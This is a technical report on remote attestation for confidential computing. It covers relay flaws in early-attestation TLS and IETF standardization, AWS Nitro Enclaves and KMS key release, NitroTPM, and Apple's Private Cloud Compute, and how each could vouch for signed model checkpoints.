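Cocos AI is a platform that lets several parties compute on their confidential data inside TEEs. Its command-line tool used early attestation to connect to a program in a confidential virtual machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet reported the relay problem on October 7, 2025, and the company acknowledged it on December 14. The three told the IETF about it in January 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, a post on its website, the company told users that the findings applied to its own product and to Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and an industry proof of concept.

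On March 23, 2026, Cocos AI published a security advisory for a flaw that was added to the public vulnerability catalogue three days later as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The company moved to post-handshake attestation in version 0.9.0.

The company published two more advisories in August, both scored 9.1, for Cocos AI's verification of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP evidence. Sardar and colleagues attribute the flaws to software that didn't check the binding carefully enough. This is a different kind of failure, because even a well-designed binding gives no protection if the client doesn't compare the values.

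The industry proof of concept belonged to the attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an association of technology companies. The group declared it vulnerable on July 17, 2026, and archived it five days later.

Privasys, which makes software for running applications in TEEs, had built early attestation into its own versions of two widely used TLS libraries. It acknowledged the Cocos AI vulnerability in July release notes, published five advisories of its own on September 3, and archived the early-attestation code the next day in favour of post-handshake attestation. According to Sardar and colleagues, the evidence lacks a shared secret, the same one that TLS+RA adds.

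Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast for running software containers in confidential virtual machines, published an advisory on July 29. A CVE entry for relay attacks on Contrast followed on September 27, with a score of 9.1. Contrast 1.16.0 has an optional workaround based on lists of accepted hardware identifiers. Sardar and colleagues object that users then have to trust Edgeless Systems for the identifiers. Such a list would stop an attacker from using evidence from an unlisted machine, but it doesn't tie the evidence to the connection, so an attacker with a key leaked from a listed machine should still be able to relay that machine's evidence.

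As of November 26, 2026, Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's Private Processing as vulnerable.

### How serious the flaw is

The obvious objection to calling relay attacks a flaw in attested TLS is that the attacker needs a private key that the TEE is supposed to protect. The CVE title listed in an IETF draft (2026) describes relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Someone who steals a server's key in ordinary TLS can also impersonate the server, and that is not usually considered a flaw in TLS.

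This makes the attack less likely, but customers pay for attestation because they want protection that doesn't depend on how the operator handles keys. TLS+RA shows that such protection is possible. The objection is stronger when the TEE replaces its key often, because a stolen key is then useful only for a short time.

Steve Van Lare, an engineering executive at the confidential-computing company Anjuna, accepts the finding but argues that commentators have exaggerated it. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) attributes the flaw to one way of binding evidence to a connection, not to the hardware. He recommends having the TEE attest before it receives its secrets, as Anjuna's own product does. He is right that the hardware is not at fault, since none of these relay attacks requires breaking the processor, but they can still send a customer's data to the wrong server.

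Sardar and colleagues maintain a list of 39 advisories and 20 CVE entries against early attestation, but some of these concern key storage or data parsing and have little to do with relays. The list is in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it has no official standing there. Its scores are also inconsistent. The September version, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives the five main Privasys advisories a score of 7.4. The timeline in the November version gives the same five a score of 9.1, while another part of that version still gives two of them 7.4.

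Sardar and colleagues also write that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has confirmed the problem, but the statement they quote is about whether confidential computing is sufficient for digital sovereignty and doesn't mention the flaw. Sardar co-authored the IETF's main post-handshake proposal, so he has a stake in which approach is adopted.

The central finding is better supported than the tally. Two academic conferences accepted the analyses, and Cocos AI and Privasys acknowledged the relay problem and switched to post-handshake attestation.

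### Where the IETF stands

The IETF's SEAT working group (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) is responsible for standardizing attested connections. Its charter requires evidence to be bound to the connection and rules out changes to TLS itself. The group had not settled on a standard by late November 2026.

The original early-attestation draft was withdrawn on July 23, 2026. A successor draft, which had reached its ninth revision by November, keeps the approach but changes what the evidence covers and adds optional attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues maintain that it remains open to relays because the evidence still doesn't cover a shared secret. They say the post-handshake attestation may prevent relays, but they see no reason to keep the early attestation in that case. The argument for keeping it is speed, since evidence sent during the handshake needs no extra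 round trip.

Another proposal, *FACTS-TLS* (2026), would have given the server an additional encryption key to combine the speed of early attestation with the stronger binding of later attestation. It had been archived by September 2, leaving the successor draft and the post-handshake proposal as the main candidates.

### What this means for a key that signs files

When a TEE signs a file, there is no session for an attacker to relay. The signature covers the file's contents, so anyone can copy the file, the signature and the evidence to another machine without changing what they prove.

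A leaked key does more damage in checkpoint signing than in TLS, because readers of old files can't refuse old evidence the way TLS clients can. The evidence covers only the public key, so it still verifies when a thief attaches it to a file signed on another computer. Covering only the public key was one of the choices that failed every goal in the ProVerif study. The thief doesn't need to contact the TEE, which may have shut down years earlier.

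The TLS remedies aren't available either, because the reader of the file isn't present when the TEE signs it. The two can't agree on a shared secret, and the reader can't ask for new evidence afterwards. Weak random numbers are a greater concern than in TLS for the same reason. If researchers discover years later that a processor generated predictable keys, anyone who can reconstruct a key can forge signatures that appear to date from before the discovery.

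The closest equivalent to TLS+RA's shared secret is the hash of the file. If the TEE requests evidence with that hash in the report data, someone who has stolen only the signing key can't produce matching evidence for a different file.

The equivalent of diversion can also occur if a developer runs the same signing program on two machines and an inspector has examined only one of them, because both machines produce equally acceptable signatures. To tell the signatures apart, a reader needs both evidence that includes the chip's identifier and a list of the inspected chips from someone other than the developer.

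## AWS Nitro Enclaves: the public-key field and key release by KMS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Nitro Enclaves in 2020. Their evidence has separate fields for a public key, a nonce and a file's hash, whereas Intel and AMD evidence has one small field that the software inside the TEE has to use for all three. The AWS key management service checks the Nitro evidence before it releases a secret.

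A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine that a customer splits off from a larger one, called the parent instance, rented from EC2, Amazon's server rental service. The Nitro Hypervisor separates the enclave's processor cores and memory from the parent, so the customer's own administrators can't read them. Gonzalez explains in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* that an enclave has no persistent storage and communicates only through a socket to the parent. A key that the enclave generates therefore disappears when the enclave stops, unless the program sends it out.

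### The fields of the attestation document

AWS calls its evidence an attestation document. Only software inside the enclave can request one, and the hypervisor creates and signs it. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* defines nine fields, the last three of which are optional:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| module_id | The hypervisor module that issued the document |
| timestamp | The time the hypervisor created the document, in milliseconds |
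| digest | The hash function behind the measurements, always SHA-384 |
| pcrs | The measurements, in up to 32 numbered registers |
| certificate | A certificate for the key that signed the document, up to 1,024 bytes |
| cabundle | The certificates that link it to AWS's root, up to 1,024 bytes each |
| public_key | A key that the enclave supplies, up to 1,024 bytes |
| user_data | Any data that the enclave supplies, up to 1,024 bytes |
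| nonce | A random number from the checking party, up to 1,024 bytes |

An attestation document without the optional fields is about 5 KiB. It includes a timestamp, which SGX quotes lack. The timestamp comes from AWS's hypervisor, so the customer who runs the enclave can't change it.

AWS's developer notes, *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, are inconsistent about the size limits. They give 1,024 bytes for all three optional fields in one place, but elsewhere say verifiers should reject a user_data or nonce field longer than 512 bytes. A program that has to satisfy every verifier should therefore keep those two fields to at most 512 bytes.

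The public_key field is large enough for an entire RSA or elliptic-curve key, so the verifier doesn't have to match a separate key against a hash. ML-DSA, a newer signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, has public keys of at least 1,312 bytes, which are too large for the field. An enclave that signs with ML-DSA would have to put a hash of the key in the document instead.

### What the registers measure

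AWS stores the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes six:

| Register | What AWS hashes |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave's image file |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and the first files it loads at boot |
| PCR2 | The customer's application |
| PCR3 | The parent instance's IAM role, an identity that determines which AWS services it may use |
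| PCR4 | The parent instance's ID |
| PCR8 | The certificate that the customer used to sign the image file |

The build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, so anyone who can rebuild the image exactly can get the reference values. PCR3 is the SHA-384 hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the role's full name, which includes the customer's account number. A client that knows which role to expect can therefore tell apart two companies running the same image. A basic RA-TLS certificate doesn't allow this, because it identifies only the program.

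PCR8 resembles SGX's MRSIGNER. A key policy that checks PCR8 keeps working after an image is updated, but it also accepts any older image signed with the same certificate. AWS recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3. The customer can keep old images out by using short-lived certificates, because AWS's launch tool will not start an image whose signing certificate has expired.

If a customer starts an enclave in debug mode, every register in its attestation documents is zero. A verifier that compares PCR0 with a real measurement will therefore reject the enclave, whereas an SGX client has to check for debug mode separately.

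The hypervisor locks the first 16 registers when the enclave starts, so they don't cover anything the program loads later. The program can add hashes to the remaining registers and lock them itself, and the attestation document includes all locked registers. For example, a program that downloads a training script could record the script's hash in one of these registers before running it. The verifier would still have to read the program's code to confirm that it always does this.

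### From the signature to AWS's root

The document uses CBOR, a compact binary format, and AWS signs it according to COSE, a standard for signing CBOR data. The signed object has four parts: a protected header that names the signature algorithm, an empty unprotected header, the document, and a 96-byte signature on the P-384 elliptic curve. To verify it, a program goes through these steps:

1. It decodes the object and separates the document from the signature.
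2. It checks that the six mandatory fields are present and that every field is within its size limit.
3. It follows the chain from the signing certificate through the intermediate certificates to AWS's root certificate.
4. It checks that every certificate is within its validity period, that the root and intermediate certificates may sign other certificates, and that the last one may only sign data.
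5. It reconstructs the exact bytes that the hypervisor signed, which include the protected header and the document, and verifies the signature with the public key in the signing certificate.
6. It compares the registers with its reference values, and the nonce with the one it sent.

As with RA-TLS, the verifier needs its own trusted copy of the root certificate. Gonzalez loads the root from a separate file and skips the copy in the attestation document. AWS publishes the root's fingerprint so that verifiers can check their copy.

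AWS doesn't use certificate revocation lists, so it tells verifiers to turn off checks against them. If someone stole a hypervisor's signing key, verifiers would have to wait for the key's certificate to expire.

### A certificate that expires in three hours

The root certificate lasts 30 years, but the certificate for the key that signs the document expires three hours after AWS issues it, according to Gonzalez. The short lifetime suits a service that checks evidence immediately. A thief who steals the signing key can fool such a service for three hours at most.

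A verifier that follows AWS's instructions must reject an attestation document that was stored the day before, even though nothing about the enclave or the signature has changed. AWS requires the current date to fall within the validity period of every certificate in the chain, and by the next day at least one has expired.

Later readers can instead check whether each certificate was valid at the time given by the document's timestamp. Standard certificate libraries let the caller choose the date, so this takes little extra work. Gonzalez's sample code turns off the date check, although he says that a verifier should check for expired certificates. His code would accept a stored document, but it would also accept one with a timestamp from long after the certificate expired.

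Checking against the timestamp gives limited assurance, because the key that signs the timestamp is the one whose validity the reader wants to establish. Someone who stole an old signing key years later could create a new document, date it within the original three hours, and pass every check. To rule this out, the reader needs an independent record that the document existed before the certificate expired, such as an entry in a transparency log.

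In other respects, a Nitro document is easier to archive than an Intel quote. It includes its own certificate chain, so a reader can verify it with only a trusted copy of AWS's root certificate and the reference values. Verifying an Intel quote also requires revocation lists and patch information.

### How KMS releases a key

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) stores customers' keys and performs operations with them on request. Each key has a policy that specifies who may use it and under what conditions. Suppose a customer has encrypted a confidential dataset with a data key, and then encrypted the data key with a key in KMS. An enclave can get the data key in six steps:

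1. The program in the enclave generates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
2. It requests an attestation document with the RSA public key in the public_key field.
3. It sends KMS a Decrypt request that contains the encrypted data key and the document. The request passes through the parent instance and needs credentials for a role that may use the KMS key.
4. KMS checks that the document came from a genuine Nitro enclave and compares its registers with the values in the key's policy.
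5. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the public key from the document.
6. The program decrypts the reply with its private key.

The parent instance never has access to the data key. According to AWS's *RecipientInfo* (2025), KMS supports only RSA-OAEP with SHA-256 for the encryption in step 5, so the enclave can't use an elliptic-curve key for this purpose.

A policy can require specific values for PCR0 or any other register, including customer-defined registers. Under the sample policies in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, KMS denies a request that has no attestation document, because the condition isn't met.

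One such condition isn't enough if another part of the policy allows the same operation without an attestation document. AWS warns that the default key policy gives the customer's account full access, including permission to decrypt, and suggests removing that permission. An administrator with the remaining permissions could still rewrite the policy and replace the expected measurement with that of another program. Key release therefore protects a secret from the customer's administrators only if none of them can change the policy alone.

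KMS records the register values from attested requests in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, so an auditor can see the measurements of the enclaves that received access to a key.

This exchange doesn't need a nonce, because someone who resends an old request gets a reply that only the original enclave can decrypt. *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* lets services omit the nonce for the same reason when a request changes nothing on their side. If the enclave's private key leaks, however, the thief can attach the old attestation document to new requests and read the replies. The thief would also need credentials for the role, which the operator of the parent instance may well have. If KMS follows the rule AWS gives other verifiers, the old document stops working when its certificate expires, at most three hours later.

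### KMS can't sign for an enclave

KMS can also store signing keys, so a customer might hope to have KMS sign a file only when a particular enclave asks. AWS lists the operations that accept an attestation document, and in each case KMS encrypts the secret part of the reply to the enclave's public key:

- Decrypt returns the decrypted data.
- DeriveSharedSecret returns a secret computed from a KMS key and another party's public key.
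- GenerateDataKey returns a new symmetric key, along with a copy encrypted by a KMS key.
- GenerateDataKeyPair returns a new private key and its public key, along with a copy of the private key encrypted by a KMS key.
- GenerateRandom returns random bytes.

KMS cannot check an enclave's attestation when it signs, because none of the six request parameters defined in AWS's *Sign* can hold an attestation document. A customer can allow the enclave's role to call Sign, but the enclave normally uses the parent instance's role, so any program on the parent with the same credentials could get a signature on any file. The signature would show only that someone with permission to use the KMS key requested it.

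The enclave therefore has to hold a signing key itself, and the simplest way is to generate one. Alternatively, it can get one from KMS with GenerateDataKeyPair, which can produce elliptic-curve keys as well as RSA keys. KMS normally lets an RSA key either encrypt or sign, but not both. According to AWS's *GenerateDataKeyPair*, that rule doesn't apply to these pairs because customers use them outside KMS.

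A key pair from KMS can survive an enclave restart. The program stores the encrypted private key outside the enclave, and the next enclave with an acceptable measurement asks KMS to decrypt it. SGX sealing also preserves a key across restarts but ties it to one chip, whereas here the KMS key policy decides who can recover it. This arrangement is a disadvantage for signing because KMS generates the private key outside the enclave, and anyone who can change the policy may be able to obtain it later.

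Either kind of signing key must also appear in an attestation document, or a reader can't connect its signatures to the enclave. The public_key field in a KMS request already contains the RSA encryption key, so the program can either request a second document for the signing key or put the signing key's hash in user_data.

### A signing key or a file's hash

*Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* describes two ways for an enclave to authenticate its output. A service can check the enclave's signatures with the key in public_key, or the enclave can use user_data to "sign off on an operation it has completed".

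An enclave program can vouch for a checkpoint in two ways. In the first, it generates a signing key in advance and requests an attestation document with the public half in `public_key`. When it later vouches for a checkpoint, it signs the checkpoint's hash with that key. A reader verifies the document and uses the public key in it to check the signature on the file. In the second, the program has no signing key. It puts the checkpoint's 48-byte SHA-384 hash in `user_data` and requests a document when it vouches for the checkpoint. A reader verifies the document and compares the hash in it with the file's hash.

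If a thief copies all of the enclave's memory at 3 p.m., the first method gives them the signing key. They can then sign a different file on any computer, and the 9 a.m. document will support the forgery. With the second method, the enclave holds no signing key, so the thief would need the hypervisor's signing key or enough control over the enclave to make it request another document. Copying memory alone doesn't make the documents for existing files less reliable.

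In the first method, the timestamp shows when the key existed, but the signature on the file has no reliable date. In the second, the timestamp shows that the enclave had the file's hash by 2 p.m.

Attesting a file's hash requires a new attestation document for every file, while one document attesting a signing key covers any number of files. This difference matters for a service that signs thousands of small messages, but hardly matters for training checkpoints, since a 5 KiB document is negligible next to the model's weights.

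Like other platforms, the hypervisor signs whatever the program gives it, so both methods depend on the program to describe the file truthfully.

*Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* warns that the public key does not by itself prevent replay, the reuse of an old message. A checkpoint's signature stays tied to that file, but a developer could still present last month's checkpoint as the latest one. A signed record of the step number and the previous checkpoint makes this easier to detect.

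### AWS as host and root of trust

AWS both vouches for a Nitro enclave and runs the machine, whereas with SGX, Intel vouches for the chip and a different company usually runs the machine. AWS writes the hypervisor that measures the enclave and keeps the root's private key in its own certificate service. When the customer uses KMS, AWS also verifies its own evidence. Outsiders can verify the evidence themselves with the published root certificate, but they still depend on AWS to sign only accurate documents.

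In conference slides, AWS (2026) says that the Nitro System eliminated its operators' access to customers' machines in 2017, that an outside company, NCC, reviewed its security claims in 2023, and that its new Nitro Isolation Engine has formally verified isolation between virtual machines. These are good reasons to expect that another customer's virtual machine or an AWS technician can't read an enclave's memory. They don't prevent AWS from signing a false attestation document if it decided to or a government compelled it.

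How much the reliance on AWS's signature matters for checkpoints depends on who trained the model. If the developer rents servers from AWS, the signature comes from a separate company that would risk its reputation by lying. If Amazon trained the model, the auditor is relying on the company it is auditing.

Putting both roles in one company also makes physical attacks harder. Anyone can buy an SGX machine and attack it at home, but AWS owns the machines that sign Nitro documents, so a physical attack would normally require access to an AWS building.

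The document also contains less information about the platform than Intel's or AMD's evidence. It has no field for the hypervisor's version, so a verifier can't refuse a host that lacks a security patch. If AWS disclosed a serious hypervisor bug in 2028, someone reading a document from 2026 would know only when it was signed and which AWS module signed it, and would have to ask AWS whether that host was affected.

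### NitroTPM for ordinary instances

A Nitro enclave gets only processor cores and memory from its parent, so it can't use the parent's GPUs to train a large model. On September 23, 2025, AWS extended attestation to ordinary EC2 instances, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists supported types that include the P5 and P6 GPU servers and the Trn2 servers, which use Amazon's own training chips.

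The extension relies on NitroTPM, a virtual version of the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records which software a computer loads as it starts. The customer builds a machine image along with its reference measurements, launches an instance from it, and requests an attestation document. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* states that this document has the same structure as an enclave's, except that `nitrotpm_pcrs` replaces `pcrs`, and that its certificate chain leads to the same AWS root.

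PCR numbers mean different things for enclaves and instances, so a policy for an enclave won't work for an instance. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR4 covers the boot software and PCR12 covers the command line passed to it. A customer can check both, or use PCR7, which covers the rules about which signed boot software may run. A policy based on PCR7 keeps working after updates but also accepts older images signed with the same certificate. AWS keeps PCR0 and PCR1 constant so that updates to its own early boot code don't break customers' policies, which means that verifiers can't detect those updates.

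PCR4 can stand for the whole image because the boot software contains hashes of what it loads next. AWS recommends a read-only root filesystem and dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of the filesystem against a hash. The command line holds that hash, so an attacker who can change the command line may be able to substitute a different filesystem. AWS's tool for computing reference measurements originally left out PCR12. GitHub's advisory *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (December 2025) rated the severity of the omission 6.0 out of 10, and the fix added PCR12 by default. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in WhatsApp's Private Processing.

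NitroTPM attestation documents work with the same five KMS operations, so KMS can't sign for an attested instance either. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* says that KMS uses neither the nonce nor user_data, and that the public key must be an RSA key. A training program can still attest to a checkpoint's hash by putting it in user_data, but readers will have to verify the document themselves.

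An ordinary instance also lacks an enclave's built-in barrier against its administrators. If the image lets an administrator log in with full privileges, that person can request an attestation document containing any public key or file hash, and the boot measurements will still match. AWS provides a sample image with no interactive access, but AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* makes the customer responsible for the configuration. Anyone relying on a checkpoint's attestation document therefore has to examine the entire machine image, including its login settings and every service that runs with full privileges.

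## Apple Private Cloud Compute: node keys and the public software log

A company that uses Nitro Enclaves chooses which measurements its key policy will accept. An iPhone user can't do the same, because they don't know which software Apple's servers should be running. Apple therefore keeps a public log of the software it has released for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service it introduced in 2024 to run AI models too large for its phones and computers. The phone looks up each server's measurements in the log and sends nothing to a server whose software isn't there.

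Apple intends Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to prevent anyone except the user from reading a request, including Apple's own staff while a server is processing it. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) distinguishes privacy that depends on a promise about how an AI service handles data from privacy that depends on technical limits on what the service can do. Apple is attempting the second with PCC.

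### One request, from phone to server

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone to see how it handles a request. Their account and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the launch announcement, together give these steps for summarizing a note:

1. The device decides whether its own models can do the job. When Dittmar and colleagues tested macOS 15.4, proofreading stayed on the device and summaries went to PCC. The device doesn't tell the user which it chose, and no setting keeps everything local.
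2. It takes two credentials from storage: a one-time token for this request, and the longer-lived token it used to obtain a batch of one-time tokens. Apple issues both with blind signatures, which let it sign a token without being able to recognize the token later.
3. It asks a load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes, and gets back a small selection that are probably free.
4. A program called privatecloudcomputed checks the evidence from these nodes.
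5. The device encrypts the prompt with a payload key, then encrypts that key to the public key of each node that passed.
6. It sends everything through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the device's network address but can't read the request.
7. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token, and a node decrypts the request, checks the longer-lived token, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

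The device encrypts data directly to the node's key in the attestation evidence, so load balancers and gateways handle only ciphertext. This also prevents the relay attacks on attested TLS, because an attacker who forwards a genuine node's evidence receives data that only that node can decrypt.

### The keys in a node

PCC nodes were originally all servers built around Apple's own chips. Each contains a Secure Enclave, the separate security processor that also protects passcodes on iPhones. The Secure Enclave is involved with several keys that have different purposes.

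The node uses one private key to decrypt requests. Apple says the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from duplicating or extracting it. An RA-TLS key, by contrast, sits in its enclave's ordinary memory, where a bug like Heartbleed could expose it. An attacker who exploited a similar bug in Apple's request-handling software might read the requests it was processing, but shouldn't be able to take the key and use it elsewhere.

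Each node's identity keys derive from the UID, a unique secret built into its Secure Enclave. Apple certifies these keys before the node goes into service. Unlike Intel's certificates, Apple's distinguish the company's own servers from every other machine with the same kind of chip. Anyone can buy a Mac with a Secure Enclave, but it won't have a PCC certificate, and a user's device won't send data to a node without a valid one. This makes diversion attacks harder, because the attacker would have to get hold of a server that Apple had certified.

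The Secure Enclave generates new random keys for the node's data volume at every reboot and doesn't save the old ones, so anything the node wrote to that volume becomes unreadable when it restarts.

An attacker who extracted a node's decryption key could read the requests that devices had encrypted to that node, including any the attacker had recorded earlier. Apple limits this damage by having each device encrypt to only a few nodes. The load balancer has no information about who sent a request, so an attacker who controls one node can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. Apple says outsiders can check the load balancer's choices statistically, in case an attacker controls it as well as a node.

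### The attestation bundle

Apple calls a node's evidence an attestation bundle. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* names two published projects that handle these bundles. CloudAttestation builds and validates them, and Thimble contains privatecloudcomputed, which uses CloudAttestation on the user's device.

To apply Apple's rule, the device needs a chain from Apple's certificate to the node's identity, and from that identity to both the decryption key and the node's software measurements. Leaving out either link would allow the same substitutions as skipping a check in RA-TLS.

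A device can learn more about a running PCC node from its measurements than it could about most TEEs, where a measured program can load other code after launch. A PCC node can run only code listed in a trust cache, a set of hashes that Apple has signed and approved for that specific node. The Secure Enclave loads this list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. Apple also blocks the node from compiling new code as it runs. So a device that knows what a node was allowed to run at startup also knows what it is allowed to run now.

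Configuration may be a gap in PCC's attestation. Apple's Security Guide for PCC has a chapter on properties that operators can change during a boot session. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' published documents, lists an appendix naming the programs that read these properties, so researchers at least know where to look. Trail of Bits found a flaw of this kind in WhatsApp's Private Processing, where a settings file was unmeasured.

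Apple approves code for individual nodes, so if the approval itself went into the measurement, every server would appear to run different software. The Security Guide's appendix on "canonicalization" explains how to construct a release from a node's signed startup ticket. That calculation has to leave out the node-specific parts for thousands of nodes to match one entry in the log.

### The device's rule and the log

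The device encrypts its payload key only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the public log. In remote attestation terms, the device is both verifier and relying party, and the log supplies its reference values.

Apple has committed to logging the measurements of all code that runs on PCC. Apple compares the log's structure to that of the log behind iMessage Contact Key Verification, which lets people check that Apple hasn't substituted someone else's key for a friend's.

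The device needs to check inclusion, meaning that a node's release is in the log, because it decides about one release at one moment. Consistency, meaning that the current log extends earlier versions, matters to people who monitor the log over time, and Apple gives researchers a tool to check it.

Neither check stops an operator from keeping two logs. Apple could show a targeted phone a log with one extra release and show everyone else the log without it, and each version would be internally consistent. Detecting this requires someone to compare what different people saw. Apple's devices keep a record for this purpose, the Apple Intelligence Report, which the Security Guide says contains the transparency data on the device. A suspicious user could compare it with the log that researchers see. Hiding the user's identity also helps, as long as it hides who is consulting the log as well as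 who is sending requests. Meta addresses the same risk in Private Processing by having Cloudflare keep its log.

An append-only log also keeps every old release, including any with known security holes, so a device can't tell from inclusion alone whether a node is up to date. Retiring old software requires another mechanism, such as an expiry date on the log entry or Apple's refusal to approve the old code for its nodes.

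### Ninety days, and a copy to run at home

Researchers can do little with a measurement unless they also have the software it measures. Apple promised to publish the software images for each production release within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever comes sooner.

The device checks only that the release is in the log, so it may send requests to software that nobody outside Apple has examined. If Apple, or someone who had taken over its release process, logged a malicious build, researchers might have to wait up to three months to inspect it. Apple still couldn't substitute a harmless image, because its hash wouldn't match the logged one. The log therefore makes misconduct likely to be discovered later but doesn't prevent it.

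Researchers can run the published images in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which needs a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. They can:

- list the releases and check that the log is consistent
- download the files for a release
- start the release in a virtual machine and send requests to small demonstration models
- change the software and attach a debugger

According to Apple, ordinary programs run in the research environment exactly as they do on a real node, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and startup process for a virtual machine. The environment includes a virtual Secure Enclave, which outsiders hadn't been able to study before. Researchers can use the environment to look for bugs in how PCC handles data, but they can't use it to test how the physical Secure Enclave protects a key, and it doesn't include the real models.

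Apple also offers bounties of up to $1,000,000 for reports of ways to remotely run arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions, $250,000 for ways to access a user's request data outside the protected nodes, and $100,000 for ways to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

### What a log adds to attestation

Attestation lets a device verify which software a node runs, but the device still needs a reason to accept that software. Without a public log, the reason would be Apple's approval, which a phone could check through Apple's signature on the code, much as an SGX client can accept anything signed with a publisher's key. Apple could then sign a special build for one server, use it on a few people, and delete it. Their phones would accept the build, and nobody else would know it had existed.

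With a public log, Apple can't get phones to accept a build without listing it where outsiders can find it. Apple keeps the convenience of a publisher's signature, since phones still accept updates without anyone sending them new reference values, but it can't use that signature in secret. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) addresses the same problem, that users of attested systems still have to place some trust in them, and proposes transparency as the remedy.

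The log's benefit depends on researchers inspecting the PCC images. If none did, Apple could openly log a bad release without consequence, so the images, tools and bounties matter as much as the log's cryptography.

Attested DNS, a 2025 proposal, also uses a public ledger, but for DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A name server would list a TEE's key under a domain name only after the TEE presented evidence that met the domain's policy. The ledger would record the policies, evidence and keys, so anyone could audit what the name server accepted. Services from many operators could share the ledger.

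Apple's log lists software releases, and each phone checks the nodes' evidence itself. With attested DNS, the name server checks the evidence, so an ordinary browser benefits without checking any, provided that enough other clients do check and would notice a bad entry. This suits the open web, where nobody can update every client at once. Apple controls both the phones and the servers, so it could put the check in the phone. The attested DNS ledger would be more useful for investigating an old incident, because it would show which keys and evidence a service had registered, while Apple's log shows only what its servers were permitted to run.

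### How a server gets its certificate

A device can't use the log to check whether a node is genuine hardware. It relies on the certificate for that, and so on whatever Apple did before issuing it.

Apple says it inventories each server's components and photographs them in high resolution at the factory, before it seals the server and activates a tamper switch. It inspects the servers again when they reach the data center. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process.

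The accounting firm EY has audited this part of the system. Its latest report, dated June 25, 2026, covers May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, and includes Apple's own description of the procedure. A certificate authority that Apple keeps offline signs the certificates at formal ceremonies, which can cover thousands of nodes at a time. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part. A software toolkit carries out most of the procedure, and the first step is to confirm that the team is using an approved version of it. Each node must then pass five checks before it gets a certificate. The toolkit also retrieves each node's measurements and compares them with the approved values in the transparency log, so Apple's staff and phones both use the log as a reference.

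The toolkit also checks that the offline signing hardware hasn't issued any certificates outside a ceremony. Auditors can rerun a single check on a single node and see which addresses the toolkit queries, so they can repeat the queries by hand.

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective throughout the period, to the standard of "reasonable assurance". EY's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025) covers July 31, 2024 to July 31, 2025, so the two reports overlap by three months and leave no gap between them. (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of audit reports on companies that provide services to others.)

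The audit is better evidence than Apple's word alone, because EY tested the controls and put its name to the result. But its scope is narrow, and EY gives no opinion on Apple's AI services or on its cybersecurity program as a whole. Some PCC nodes are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. EY didn't examine those companies' physical security; Apple instead reviews the companies' audit reports once a year. EY addresses its report to Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and business customers. Anyone else who reads it, including most owners of the phones that send the requests, has to agree not to rely on it.

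### Google's data centers, 2026

In June 2026 Apple announced that some new features would run on servers in Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, would go to machines with NVIDIA graphics processors. The privacy requirements stay the same, but these servers don't have the Secure Enclave or the rest of Apple's hardware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list the replacements as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors in confidential mode, and Titan, a Google security chip that checks each machine as it starts.

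A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys in place of the Secure Enclave and takes no input from outside. An isolated process does the initial parsing of each request. An attacker who sends a malformed request might take over that process, but would then need to cross into the virtual machine that holds the keys to reach one. A virtual machine is probably a weaker barrier than a separate processor, but RA-TLS has no such barrier.

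Apple doesn't rely on Intel's and NVIDIA's isolation alone. It assumes that everything from the firmware to the host's operating system could harm users, so it requires all of that software to be open to inspection. Ordinary confidential computing treats the host as an adversary, and outsiders don't need to know what it runs. Google says that it and Apple built an open-source host stack to make Apple's inspection requirement possible to meet.

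For components that an attacker could use to get data out, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from other vendors' hardware, but an attacker who steals one such key should still fail if the device requires both signatures.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. The ledger addresses diversion, because evidence from an attacker's own genuine Intel machine wouldn't match any machine on the list.

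Not all of these protections were in place on the day of the announcement. Apple wrote that the system would be "gradually ramping" towards the complete set during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the binaries, let researchers use live nodes in a research mode, and update the Security Guide later in the year. EY's second audit isn't evidence that the protections are in place, because its period ended in April and it describes nodes built on Apple silicon.

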